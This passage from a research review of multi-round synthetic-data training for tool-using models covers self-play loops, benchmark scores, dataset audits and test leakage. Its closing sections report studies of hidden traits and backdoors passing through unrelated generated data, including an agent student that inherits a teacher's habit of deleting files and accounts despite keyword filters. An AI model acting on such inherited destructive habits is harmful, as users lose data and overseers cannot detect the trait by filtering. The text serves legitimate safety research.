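Formula SPIN goes further, using the model's own formulas only as examples of what to avoid. The model always trains toward the reference, so in that respect the method resembles a loop with 100% real data. It is hardly a synthetic round by the definition used here, and its success doesn't contradict the theory of collapse.

The intensity of training in each round probably matters too. On CodeContests, one round of training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions lowered the 2B model's first-attempt score only slightly, from 0.90% to 0.85%. The models in Song and colleagues' experiment fared far worse after one round, even with filters. Costello and colleagues made a single pass over at most 2,000 examples at a low learning rate, whereas Song and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps. Separating these explanations would require repeating the code experiment with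 a filter that runs tests, alongside a control trained on human-written code.

For tool use, the improving loops suggest that a good verifier can keep training useful for correctness over several rounds, even when developers discard the old data. However, these verifiers relied on answers from outside the model. In many tool-use pipelines a model also writes the verifier, so its errors can pass straight into the training data. The loops also reused the same prompts, as many of the text experiments did, so they can't show how requests would drift.

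### Tables, SQL and JSON

Tables are in some ways closer to tool calls than code is, because a row, like a call, assigns values to named fields. In *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) tested five table generators, none of them a language model. They started with Adult, a dataset of 48,842 census records with fields such as age and education, and trained each generator on its own previous output for ten rounds. Their score averages how well the generated data matches the original in each column and in each pair of columns.

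| Generator | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copula-GAN (neural network with fitted curves) | 88.9% | 49.3% |
| CTGAN (neural network) | 86.3% | 57.4% |
| TVAE (neural network) | 89.3% | 65.6% |
| Copula with a standard curve fitted to each column | 84.5% | 78.7% |
| Copula that copies each column's observed values | 96.4% | 95.3% |

A copula describes how columns vary together, separately from the distribution of each column. The most stable generator, which the researchers designed, stores the observed distribution of every column and samples from it, adding some noise to protect privacy. It is close to the copying model from the section on mathematics, which would lose overall variety very slowly with about 39,000 rows per round. Rare categories could still disappear, and an average score like this one would barely change if they did.

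Matching the distribution of each column also doesn't guarantee realistic rows. In a separate test on five datasets without repeated rounds, Diaz Ramos and colleagues trained classifiers on generated data and tested them on real data. Accuracy fell by 17.0% with their own generator, which was the most stable, and by 8.7% with TVAE. They suggest that their generator misses some of the more complex relationships between columns. A flight-booking dataset with the same problem could have realistic proportions of origins, destinations and dates but include many routes that no airline flies. A developer who monitored each argument separately would miss this.

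Xu and colleagues also ran repeated rounds on tabular data, using a copula generator. They found that enlarging the synthetic dataset each round kept its quality stable, as their theory predicts.

*SPFT-SQL* (2025) applies self-play to writing SQL queries. Song and colleagues describe an early experiment on logical expressions by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in which the share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on its own JSON, so they offer only indirect evidence on how argument values and their combinations would change over repeated rounds of training on tool calls.

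## Multi-round training of tool-using models

Four studies have trained models for tool use over two to six rounds of generating data and training on it. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the main ones all scored higher on benchmarks at the end than at the start. None of the studies measured whether the generated requests stayed close to those of real users, so their evidence on realism is indirect.

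### What each loop leaves to the model

*ToolACE-DEV* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B on descriptions of 26,522 tools and on 20,000 examples written by GPT-4. Then, in each of three rounds, it gave the model 10,000 new requests. For each request, the model generated some tools that might help, wrote several candidate calls, and kept the call it had produced most often. Simple rules removed malformed tools and calls to tools or arguments that didn't exist. The model then trained on the remaining tools and calls, none of which had ever been run.

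Zhang and colleagues' LoopTool used Qwen3-32B for most of the writing and judging, and the student model being trained wrote very little. The student trained on 18,304 examples per round. The first round used only seed data, which came from simulated conversations about real and invented tools. Fresh seed examples then fell to 31%, 15% and 8% of the training set over the next three rounds. A model also wrote the seed conversations, so these examples did not anchor the training to real data.

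*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a model write almost all of its own training data. It uses two copies of the model, a generator and a solver. For each task, the generator writes a request, a menu of tools and the correct call, and the solver learns to produce that call. In each round, the generator trains first and then writes 10,000 tasks, and filters keep 2,000 of them for the solver.

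This training starts from "zero data" in the sense that it is given no examples, but people still set the mix of tasks. Each prompt to the generator specifies one of 32 domains, chosen with equal probability, and the number of tools and calls. About 82% of the tasks need one call and the rest need two.

In *Close the Loop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used models to play the user, the assistant and the server. Their system, InfTool, started from 17,713 descriptions of web services on the RapidAPI marketplace, which a language model merged into 3,059 tools. The researchers write that each improved model produces better data for the next round, but they also list a separate model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the data generator, so it is unclear how much of the data the trained model wrote.

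| Study | Trained models | Rounds | Written by the trained model | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.5B to 8B | 3 | tools and calls | requests, format rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 2 to 6 | 4% to 6% of the reference calls from round 2 | tools, requests, other calls, tool replies |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | 0.5B to 3B | 3 to 5 | requests, tools and calls | domains, numbers of tools and calls, format rules |
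| Li and colleagues | 7B and 32B | 5 | unclear | service descriptions, other models' output |

### How much the repeated rounds added

Three of the studies used the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. A BFCL question gives the model a request and some tools, and a program usually compares the model's call with a reference call. In longer conversations, the program also checks the state of a simulated system after each turn. The benchmark's "live" part uses tools that users contributed, and its "non-live" part uses synthetic cases.

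The table shows overall scores on version 3 of the benchmark, in percent.

| Training | Before | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool, 8B | 65.19 | 71.20 | 73.00 | 74.34 | 74.93 | 74.62 | 74.24 |
| Same 8B model, seed data only | 65.19 | 71.16 | 72.18 | 73.45 | 73.26 | – | – |
| InfTool, 32B | 65.3 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | – |

Zhang and colleagues ran the most useful controls. A student that trained only on seed data, for the same number of updates, reached 73.26 by the fourth round, so the loop's advantage at that point was 1.7 points. (Their remark that performance levels off by the second round refers to this control, although its score rose by another 1.3 points in the third.)

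Another control added randomly generated examples instead of examples based on the student's errors. It finished at 72.95, slightly below the run that added no examples. In this experiment, more synthetic data helped noticeably only when it was based on the student's errors.

The InfTool model scored 65.3 after initial fine-tuning and 70.9 after five rounds of the training loop, a gain of 5.6 points. Li and colleagues emphasise the rise from 19.8 to 70.9, but 45.5 points of that came from the initial fine-tuning of a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. A model fine-tuned once on 50,000 synthetic examples scored 70.4, almost the same as the model trained in the loop. The loop's main benefit was that it needed less data, about half as much by Li and colleagues' estimate.

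The repeated rounds added even less in ToolACE-DEV. On the single-turn part of BFCL, the 8B model scored 64.5 before any training and 81.7 after the first two stages. Its best score in the three rounds that followed was 82.4.

Acikgoz and colleagues used five other benchmarks, on which the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 24.9 to 47.8 in three rounds. When they froze the generator at the start and trained only the solver, the average still reached 41.7, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the generator learning to write better tasks. Most of the untrained model's errors were structural, such as choosing the wrong tool or making the wrong number of calls, and training cut these by nearly half. Much of the improvement may therefore be basic competence that the model could have learned from almost any reasonable set of tasks.

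The Tool-R0 paper also reports that self-play beat training on "human-annotated" datasets, the best of which gave an average score of 46.1. It lists Tool-R0's average as 47.8, but the five published scores average 47.3, so the lead is about one point. Huang and colleagues describe at least two of those datasets, ToolACE and Hammer, as products of stronger models. The comparison is therefore between kinds of synthetic data, and doesn't show that self-play beats training on examples from real use.

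### Why the gains shrank

In ToolACE-DEV, the 8B model improved in every round, but by less each time. The 3B model got slightly worse in the last round, and the 1.5B model's score fluctuated. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models overfit after one or two rounds, which made their next batch of data less varied. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not measure the data's variety.

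They suggest that the 8B model learned less from its own data as it became more confident. Their voting rule would have this effect. Suppose a model chooses between two calls and picks the right one 60% of the time. If it makes five attempts and keeps the more common call, it keeps the right one 68% of the time. If the model then learned to reproduce this mix, the same vote would raise the figure to 81% in the next round and 95% in the one after, leaving almost nothing for further voting to change.

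Voting filters the model's data by its own preferences, so it also strengthens wrong ones. If the model starts by choosing correctly 40% of the time, three rounds of voting reduce this to 5%. The format rules wouldn't catch a well-formed but wrong call. The net gain in ToolACE-DEV suggests that the model's initial preference was right more often than wrong on the tested questions, probably because of the GPT-4 examples.

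LoopTool's score peaked in the fourth round. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later rounds concentrated too much on the difficult cases that remained. The data drifted between the first and fourth rounds, with the average conversation growing from 2.1 to 5.2 turns and the share of multi-turn examples rising from 50% to 71%. This drift was deliberate and seems to have helped at first, since the score on multi-turn questions rose from 31.3 to 50.9. It did not necessarily make the data less varied, because longer conversations may contain more varied requests.

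In Tool-R0, the smaller models usually peaked around the third of five rounds, while the 3B model was still improving at the end. Acikgoz and colleagues think a generator and solver that share a small base model soon reach the limit of what that model knows. LoopTool's second round also helped larger student models more, adding 1.8 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 0.6B model.

A similar pattern appears in mathematics. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the 1.5B model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7B model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating in the labels. Falling variety is therefore only one of several possible causes of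 a plateau.

Some of the late declines may also be due to chance. LoopTool's score fell by 0.7 points after the fourth round. A score near 75% on BFCL version 3, which has 4,951 questions, would have a standard error of about 0.6 points if every question counted equally. Testing every model on the same questions reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full analysis of repeated runs.

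Huang and colleagues report their best round in their main comparison, and Zhang and colleagues chose four rounds because the benchmark score peaked there. Choosing the stopping point by the test score probably makes both systems look slightly better than they are, and a developer without a reliable test would not know when to stop.

### Errors that passed the filters

LoopTool provides a rare estimate of how many wrong labels a filter lets through. After the first round, Qwen3-32B examined the cases where the student's call differed from the reference. It judged the reference wrong in 2,253 of the 18,304 seed examples (12%), all of which it had approved when it filtered the seed data. The true figure could be higher, because nobody checked the cases where the student agreed with the reference. Comparing two calls seems to reveal mistakes that the model misses when it sees only one.

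In 767 of those cases the student's call replaced the reference. The next two rounds added 1,129 and 997 such replacements, only 4% to 6% of each later training set. When Zhang and colleagues left out the checking step, the score fell by 1.7 points in both the second and third rounds. The corrections therefore helped overall, although any errors the judge missed would remain in the data.

InfTool's correction step repaired 88% of the 5,351 hallucinations (such as requests for tools that didn't exist) found in single-turn examples, but only 12% of the 3,399 found in longer conversations. Li and colleagues had to discard many of those conversations, which is the selection effect described in the section on filtering. Longer conversations are probably the most valuable examples, because real customers often change their minds or leave out details.

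Dropping the correction step did more harm. The model's score for recognising when no tool was relevant fell from 88.9 to 4.9, because it learned to call a tool for almost any question.

Some errors apparently passed all the checks. In InfTool's published example, a simulated logistics coordinator asks for the cost of sending 50 kg of frozen goods from Toronto to Montreal, but the user's profile gives the weight as 500 kg. The quote would be useless to a real coordinator with 500 kg to send. A check that looks only at the conversation would miss the error, because the call matches the request and the simulated server returns a sensible quote.

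### Requests and tools that fit too well

Tool-R0's reward for the generator includes a check that every argument value in the correct call, apart from true/false and empty values, appears word for word in the request. This check discourages the generator from inventing answers that the solver could not infer, and it makes the task easy to verify without running a tool.

Most ordinary requests would fail the check. The traveller in the earlier example wrote, "I need to get from Oslo to Lisbon on 12 March", but the correct search uses the values `OSL`, `LIS` and `2027-03-12`, none of which appears in the request. The request would pass only if the traveller wrote the airport codes and the date in the tool's format. The check also penalises "tomorrow", "the two of us" and "the same hotel as last time", because the assistant has to turn each of them into a value.

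The check also penalises many natural sequences of calls. For example, `book_flight` needs an identifier that only `search_flights` can supply, so to pass, the user would have to state an identifier they had never seen. One of Tool-R0's later tasks involves a flight and a hotel stay that have to fit together, but a second call that uses a value returned by the first would still fail the check.

The check accounts for only a fifth of the validity reward, so the generator can break the rule and still earn most of that reward. However, the generator's prompt includes the same requirement, and a small penalty in every round can add up to a large effect. Under these rules, a developer should expect requests to become more explicit over time even if the filters work as intended.

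In ToolACE-DEV, the model receives the request first and then generates tools to suit it. For a request for the cheapest flight before noon, it could create a tool with a parameter for the latest departure time. A real airline's tool may lack this parameter, so the assistant would have to retrieve all the flights and compare them. Training on tools made to suit the request probably gives the model too little practice with tools that require such extra steps.

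InfTool starts from real service descriptions, groups tools whose descriptions are similar, and has a model replace the redundant ones with a single new definition. Without this step, the overall BFCL score was 55.2 instead of 70.9, so clean definitions helped on the benchmark. Real catalogues, though, contain near-duplicates with inconsistent names. The standard BFCL questions that test choice between tools offer only two to four, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model finds the right one among dozens of similar tools.

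Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users' "idealized rationality" may not capture the ambiguity and changes of mind found in real conversations.

### Task narrowing in self-play

In self-play, a model sets tasks for itself or for a copy of itself, so the range of tasks can also narrow. Acikgoz and colleagues found that when they did not specify a domain, the number of tools or the type of conversation, the generator produced repetitive tasks from a small range, which they call mode collapse. They prevented it by choosing these features outside the model. This kept the balance between domains from drifting, but the requests within each domain could still drift.

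Yu and colleagues measured how narrow a model's own choice of tasks can be, though not for tool use or over repeated rounds. They had several models write 1,000 requests each without examples and calculated the Vendi score of each set, which estimates how many clearly different kinds of item it contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the other models scored lower. A reference set of only 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0.

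Showing a model examples from across the whole reference set raised the score to 29.1, so the models could write varied requests when given a wide enough range of examples.

Tool-R0's difficulty reward pushes against one form of narrowing, a retreat to easy tasks. The current solver attempts each task eight times. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that match the generator's call, and let $d$ be the distance from $p$ to the range between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is

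$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 0, & p = 0 \\ 1, & 0.25 \le p \le 0.75 \\ e^{-d^2/(2\times 0.12^2)}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.58 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts and 0.11 for one that it always gets right. Removing this reward lowered the final average by 4.3 points.

The formula doesn't distinguish difficult tasks from ambiguous ones. If two tools suit a request equally well, the solver may choose each half the time, which earns the full difficulty reward even though the "correct" call is arbitrary. Two further checks should remove some of these tasks. The solver scores each task for coherence, and the pipeline later drops tasks on which the solver's answers too rarely match the generator's. Both checks are self-filters, and the second would also remove some tasks that are hard but clear.

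When Tool-R0's generator and solver shared one set of weights, the average score fell by 17.4 points, the largest drop in any of its ablations. The resulting score of 30.4 was still above the starting score. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting goals, since the generator has to explore new tasks while the solver has to give exact answers. This mechanism differs from the sampling losses in the theory of model collapse. A developer may still be able to use one model for both jobs. DeepSeek used one model to prepare tasks and then trained it to solve them, but its report does not describe rewarding the model for writing tasks.

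A training loop can instead take its new tasks from written rules. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in simulated banking, retail and airline systems. During training, a language model wrote harder versions of tasks the agent had mastered, easier versions of those it never solved, and new tasks based on its recurring mistakes. The language model also looked for company rules that no existing task had used, which counters narrowing.

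The model derived each correct outcome from quoted rules and ran the required calls on the system's own tools before another model reviewed the task. This method improved the pass rate by 2.5 to 5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks.

These checks keep the data correct and make sure it covers the rules, but they don't keep it realistic. Wang and colleagues gave the simulated customers ways to tempt the agent into a mistake, such as insisting on a refund that the rules did not allow. Such customers exist, but a training set aimed at the agent's weaknesses will probably contain far more of them than a real bank has.

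### When the call format breaks down

Tool-using models can also fail suddenly for reasons unrelated to synthetic data. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on a fixed set of 300 BFCL questions. In some runs, performance abruptly fell to almost zero. No model had written new questions between rounds, so recursive training on generated data can't explain the drop.

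The cause was that reinforcement learning made a few special markers too probable. These markers indicate to the software where a tool call begins and where the model's turn ends. They first appeared in the middle of ordinary replies, and eventually the 1.5B model's output was little more than an opening marker followed by an end marker. The model still had its underlying skill, since it performed fairly well when the researchers tested it with a different format.

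The result can look like model collapse because nearly all the outputs become identical, and measured variety and accuracy would both fall sharply. But this breakdown is sudden and tied to one format, whereas the loss of rare tools or request types in model collapse should be gradual and should persist when the format changes. Retesting a failed model with another call format would help to distinguish the two.

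Format breakdown matters for the multi-round studies because LoopTool, Tool-R0 and InfTool all use reinforcement learning, and Tool-R0's models are similar in size to the ones that broke down. It probably did not cause Tool-R0's plateau, since training almost eliminated that model's format errors. In other loops, a sudden drop caused by format breakdown could easily be mistaken for an effect of synthetic data.

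The remedies also differ. Hao and colleagues found that supervised training on good trajectories before reinforcement learning stabilised the 1.5B model, although the 1.7B model still broke down occasionally. Alternating the two was also more stable, but made the models worse on unfamiliar formats and content. Neither result shows that extra real data was necessary.

### What a few rounds of benchmark scores can show

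The four studies show that repeated training on mostly synthetic tool-use data need not cause rapid damage. In the code experiments by Song and colleagues, most of the loss occurred in the first round. The main tool-use models showed no similar loss, even though ToolACE-DEV and Tool-R0 had no outside reference answers for their new tasks. LoopTool's student also kept its general abilities, scoring 87.4 on a broad knowledge test, down from 87.7 before training.

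Scores on the live part of BFCL come closest to measuring realism, because people contributed its tools. LoopTool's live score rose from 78.5 to 84.7 over four rounds. In ToolACE-DEV, the self-generated rounds raised the live score by 1.3 points and the non-live score by only 0.3. If test questions did not leak into the training data, these gains are some evidence that the models did not specialise in artificial tools. InfTool's model also improved greatly on a separate customer-service benchmark, but a model plays the customer there too.

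All of these benchmarks supply the requests and grade the responses, so they don't measure the quality of the requests that the model writes for the next round. A generator could drift until every request listed airport codes and exact dates, while the solver still answered the benchmark's more natural questions correctly using what it had learned before the loop began. The score would fall only after the unrealistic data had damaged that earlier skill, which might take more than five rounds.

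Benchmarks are also poor at detecting the loss of rare tools. Tool-R0 trains its solver on 2,000 examples per round. In the simple copying model from the section on mathematics, a tool that appears in 0.1% of them has about a 54% chance of disappearing within five rounds. If the tool were equally rare in the test, entirely losing the ability to use it would lower the score by 0.1 points. Any of the gains from better formatting or tool choice in these studies would hide that loss.

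Longer runs would help, but they would not be enough if researchers still recorded only accuracy. They would also need to save the requests from every round and compare them with a fixed sample of requests from real users. Acikgoz and colleagues list automatic measures of realism, ambiguity and coverage among the tools still missing from research on generated training data.

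## Audits of synthetic tool-use datasets

A model's benchmark score can rise even when many of its training examples are wrong, so some researchers have inspected the data directly. They have looked for faulty requests and tool calls, test questions, and traits of the model that generated the data. In each synthetic round, the next model trains on whatever the filter misses and may reproduce it.

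### Wrong records in ToolBench and ToolAlpaca

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) audited two public training sets that ChatGPT largely wrote. ToolBench has about 125,000 examples that use roughly 16,000 real web services. ToolAlpaca has 4,200 examples with simpler tools, whose documentation ChatGPT also wrote. The table gives the audit's six criteria and the share of examples that failed each.

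| Criterion | What it requires | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The request contains every detail the tools need | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | The parts of the request belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability | The available tools can fulfil the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | Argument values follow from the request, with none missing or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
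| Sufficiency | The calls cover everything the user asked for | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality | There are no unnecessary calls | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one failure | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The researchers annotated 50 examples from each set by hand and used ChatGPT to check the rest. When asked directly whether a request was specific enough, ChatGPT matched the human labels only 54% of the time on ToolBench. Agreement rose to 74% when ChatGPT instead tried to extract each value the tools needed and marked the ones it could not find.

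Wrong argument values were the most common single fault in both ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. In one example, the user wants a logo for a blog called "The Creative Mind", but the call leaves the name empty. In another, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location", and the call uses San Francisco.

The automatic check also flagged many correct calls. By the hand annotations, only 63% of the parameter errors it flagged in ToolBench were real, although it caught 92% of the real ones. Correcting for both gives a true error rate of about 33% (0.479 × 0.63 / 0.92), and the same calculation for ToolAlpaca gives 31%. These estimates are rough because each correction relies on 50 examples, but they mean that nearly a third of the examples in each set taught models to fill in arguments wrongly.

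Iskander and colleagues left out a check of function and parameter names because they found no errors in them. A filter that only compared names with the schema would therefore have accepted all these examples.

ToolBench, which uses real services, had far more errors than ToolAlpaca. The researchers suggest this is because its requests were more complex and the documentation of real services is often unclear. Using real tools makes one part of the data more realistic, but it can cause the generating model to make more mistakes.

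Filtering by the specificity criterion would also remove vague requests, and with them the examples that could teach a model to ask for missing details (see the section on filtering).

### Training on the cleaner examples

To see whether the errors mattered, Iskander and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on different subsets of ToolBench. With 10,000 random examples, the model fulfilled 35% of the test requests. With 10,000 examples that had passed all six checks, it fulfilled 52%, more than the 45% it reached with 73,000 unfiltered examples.

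Another method needs no definition of quality. It gives the model a single training example, followed by seven hand-written test requests, and measures how well the model answers them. Training on the 10,000 examples that helped least gave a pass rate of only 24%. Combining this method with the six checks raised the best result slightly, to 54%.

The results for ToolAlpaca were less clear. Vicuna-7B, another open model, reached 54% with 2,000 clean examples, 48% with 2,000 random ones and 56% with the full set. The test had only 100 requests, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

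The ToolBench test set also contained faulty requests. Researchers inspected 674 test requests, repaired some and discarded others, which left 420. Scores on the original test set therefore partly measured how models handled faulty requests.

This experiment covers one round of training, and the researchers did not measure how cleaning affected the variety of the data. It shows that wrong examples can make a model worse, but not whether the model would then write more of them.

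### What later audits found

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (2025) introduced a revised ToolBench, filtered by several model-based checkers, and assessed it on the same six criteria. The share of sound requests rose from 52.7% to 98.8%, and the share of sound call sequences from 25.6% to 81.3%. The starting figures are identical to those in the 2024 audit, so they probably weren't measured again. Of the revised sequences, 18.7% failed overall and 18.1% failed on minimality, so nearly all the remaining faults involved unnecessary calls. Wrong argument values had evidently become much less common.

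Newer data also contains errors. In LoopTool (see the previous section), the judging model found wrong reference calls in 12% of examples it had already approved. This rate is well below ToolBench's, but the two audits used different methods, so the difference may not reflect a real improvement.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) checked their own synthetic data for *When2Call* by hand. The dataset tests whether a model correctly chooses between calling a tool, asking for more information and saying that it can't help. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, wrote the new questions and answers, and the researchers inspected 50 of each type after every revision of its instructions.

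In the final version, 3 of 150 audited answers and 9 of 100 audited questions were faulty. All three faulty answers asked the user to confirm a value the user had already given. All nine faulty questions were meant to be ones the assistant could not answer. Four referred to something the user had never mentioned, three could be partly answered without a tool, and two were too vague.

The paper gives overall quality as 94% for answers and 82% for questions, but elsewhere gives 92% for questions. The counts imply 98% for answers and 91% for questions. The 94% and 82% figures appear to describe only the worst type of answer and the worst type of question.

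Ross and colleagues also note that BFCL, the source of their original test questions, sometimes uses unusually specific tools that may not be realistic. One example is a request to forecast tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. They had used BFCL's live part because people wrote it, so human authorship does not guarantee that a tool is realistic. The live scores in the previous section are therefore weaker evidence of realism.

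Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal which kinds are missing. Ross and colleagues point out that public training sets contain many examples in which the assistant calls a tool and few in which it should not. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained on such data called a tool in 738 of 1,062 cases where it should have asked a question. After further training on the researchers' own data, it called a tool in 259 of those cases.

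*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) graded 100 random examples each from ToolACE, APIGen (another public dataset) and its own data, and trained a model on each dataset. On BFCL questions that require calls to several functions, the model trained on ToolACE made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, 36% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the model trained on APIGen. This difference is easy to miss in an average score because most other BFCL categories don't require several functions.

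Most of these audits come from the people who built the data, and the criteria vary between audits. It is also hard to know how many errors a checker misses. *AutoDataBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this by planting errors in about 40,000 function-calling examples and asking a model to find and repair them. The errors affect argument values, function names, schemas, and the match between request and call. Because the researchers know where they planted the errors, they can count the ones that remain.

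### Test questions in the training data

Generated data can contain test questions even if the developer never uses the test. The questions are often public, so they may be in the generating model's training data. When a developer asks that model for varied tool-use examples, it can produce test questions with a few details changed. A model trained on these examples will score higher on the test without improving as much on other requests.

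*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much of a code benchmark models can remember. One model answered problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the output matched both the question and the reference solution in full. Even by this strict rule, they found that leakage had worsened sharply in a single month, in both base and fully trained models.

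Developers usually search for leaks by looking for long sequences of words that appear in both the training data and the test. This method misses paraphrases. Suppose a benchmark contains the first of these invented requests and a generator writes the second:

- Find me the cheapest flight from Oslo to Lisbon on 12 March that leaves before noon.
- What's the lowest fare to Porto from Bergen on the 9th of April? I have to be in the air by midday.

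The two requests share no two consecutive words, but they need the same tool, the same arguments and the same comparison of prices and times. A student model trained on the second would in effect have been trained on the first. Mixtral made many of the questions in When2Call by removing one detail from a BFCL question, which shows how easily a model can do this kind of rewriting.

There is some evidence that BFCL itself did not leak word for word into one training set. For *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool-use corpus of 20.3 billion tokens and searched it for overlap with BFCL and two other benchmarks. They found fewer than 20 matches, all false alarms, but acknowledge that this kind of search checks only for verbatim overlap.

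The corpus's developers kept known benchmark repositories out of the code they collected. This would not remove benchmark content that the generating models had already learned in training, and several versions of GPT-5 wrote part of the corpus. Detecting paraphrased benchmark items would require comparing the meaning of requests and calls, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Leakage through paraphrase is therefore a plausible risk for function-calling benchmarks, but nobody seems to have measured its size.

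### Does resemblance to the tests mean better coverage?

Acikgoz and colleagues, whose Tool-R0 models generate their own tasks, measured the cosine similarity between several training sets and the five benchmarks they used. Cosine similarity is high when the numerical representations of two texts point in nearly the same direction. On average, Tool-R0's data was more similar to the benchmarks than any of the curated datasets, and its similarity varied less from one benchmark to another.

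Tool-R0 concludes that self-play covers a broader range of tool use than curated datasets, which each reflect their makers' choices. The broader coverage is plausible, because people had set an even mix of domains for Tool-R0's tasks.

The similarity could also come from test questions the base models had memorized. Acikgoz and colleagues write that the result came "without any exposure to test data", but this can only describe the self-play training. The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, and the base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, came out in late 2024, so the models could have seen the test questions before self-play and drawn on them when writing tasks.

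Before self-play, the main 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 4% on one benchmark and 18% on another, which is slight evidence against the explanation that it remembered the tests. But most of its errors were structural, so it may have remembered the tests' subject matter without knowing how to write the calls. Repeating the comparison with a benchmark newer than the base model would help settle the question. If Tool-R0's data were still the most similar to the benchmark, memory of the test could not be the reason.

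Even the favourable explanation is weak evidence that the data is realistic. ToolAlpaca, one of the five benchmarks, uses simulated tools, so data can closely resemble it without resembling real users' requests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generating model can also pass on traits that are not visible in any example. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which they told a teacher model, for instance, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

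The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result that Cloud and colleagues also proved. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways.

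Unrelated data can transmit more than simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, and that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) also transferred. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can pass through a judge's scores even when the student never sees any text from the judge. Their judge scored outputs by the probability it assigned to them. Such scores carry much more information than a decision to accept or reject an example, so it is unclear whether an ordinary filter would have the same effect.

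Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the effect brittle. Developers who fully retrain a student from a different model family may therefore face less risk.

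Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls over ten rounds of training. They first trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had them generate number sequences. In each round, they filtered out any output that contained letters, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and had it generate the next batch. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

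In this experiment the trait faded but did not disappear. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt (the general instructions that precede a conversation), the final models stopped mentioning owls, but a measure of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-preferring models. A behavioural test run without the system prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because more of the teacher's output passed the filter. Each round also started from a fresh copy of the original model, so a loop that keeps training the same weights might behave differently and could even strengthen a trait.

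### Hidden traits in agent trajectories

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the effect on tool use. They trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans in response to 60 prompts for harmless tasks, such as reading files and making reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, such as "remove" and "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans.

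The student then received tasks in which deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one test, it only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate before acting, and software carried out its tool calls. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit.

| Student's teacher | Destructive choice first, plan only | Destructive choice first, calls executed | Executed tasks that ended in destruction |
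|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that the deletion habit did not cause all of the effect in the first test. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students copied this style. When the students could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not.

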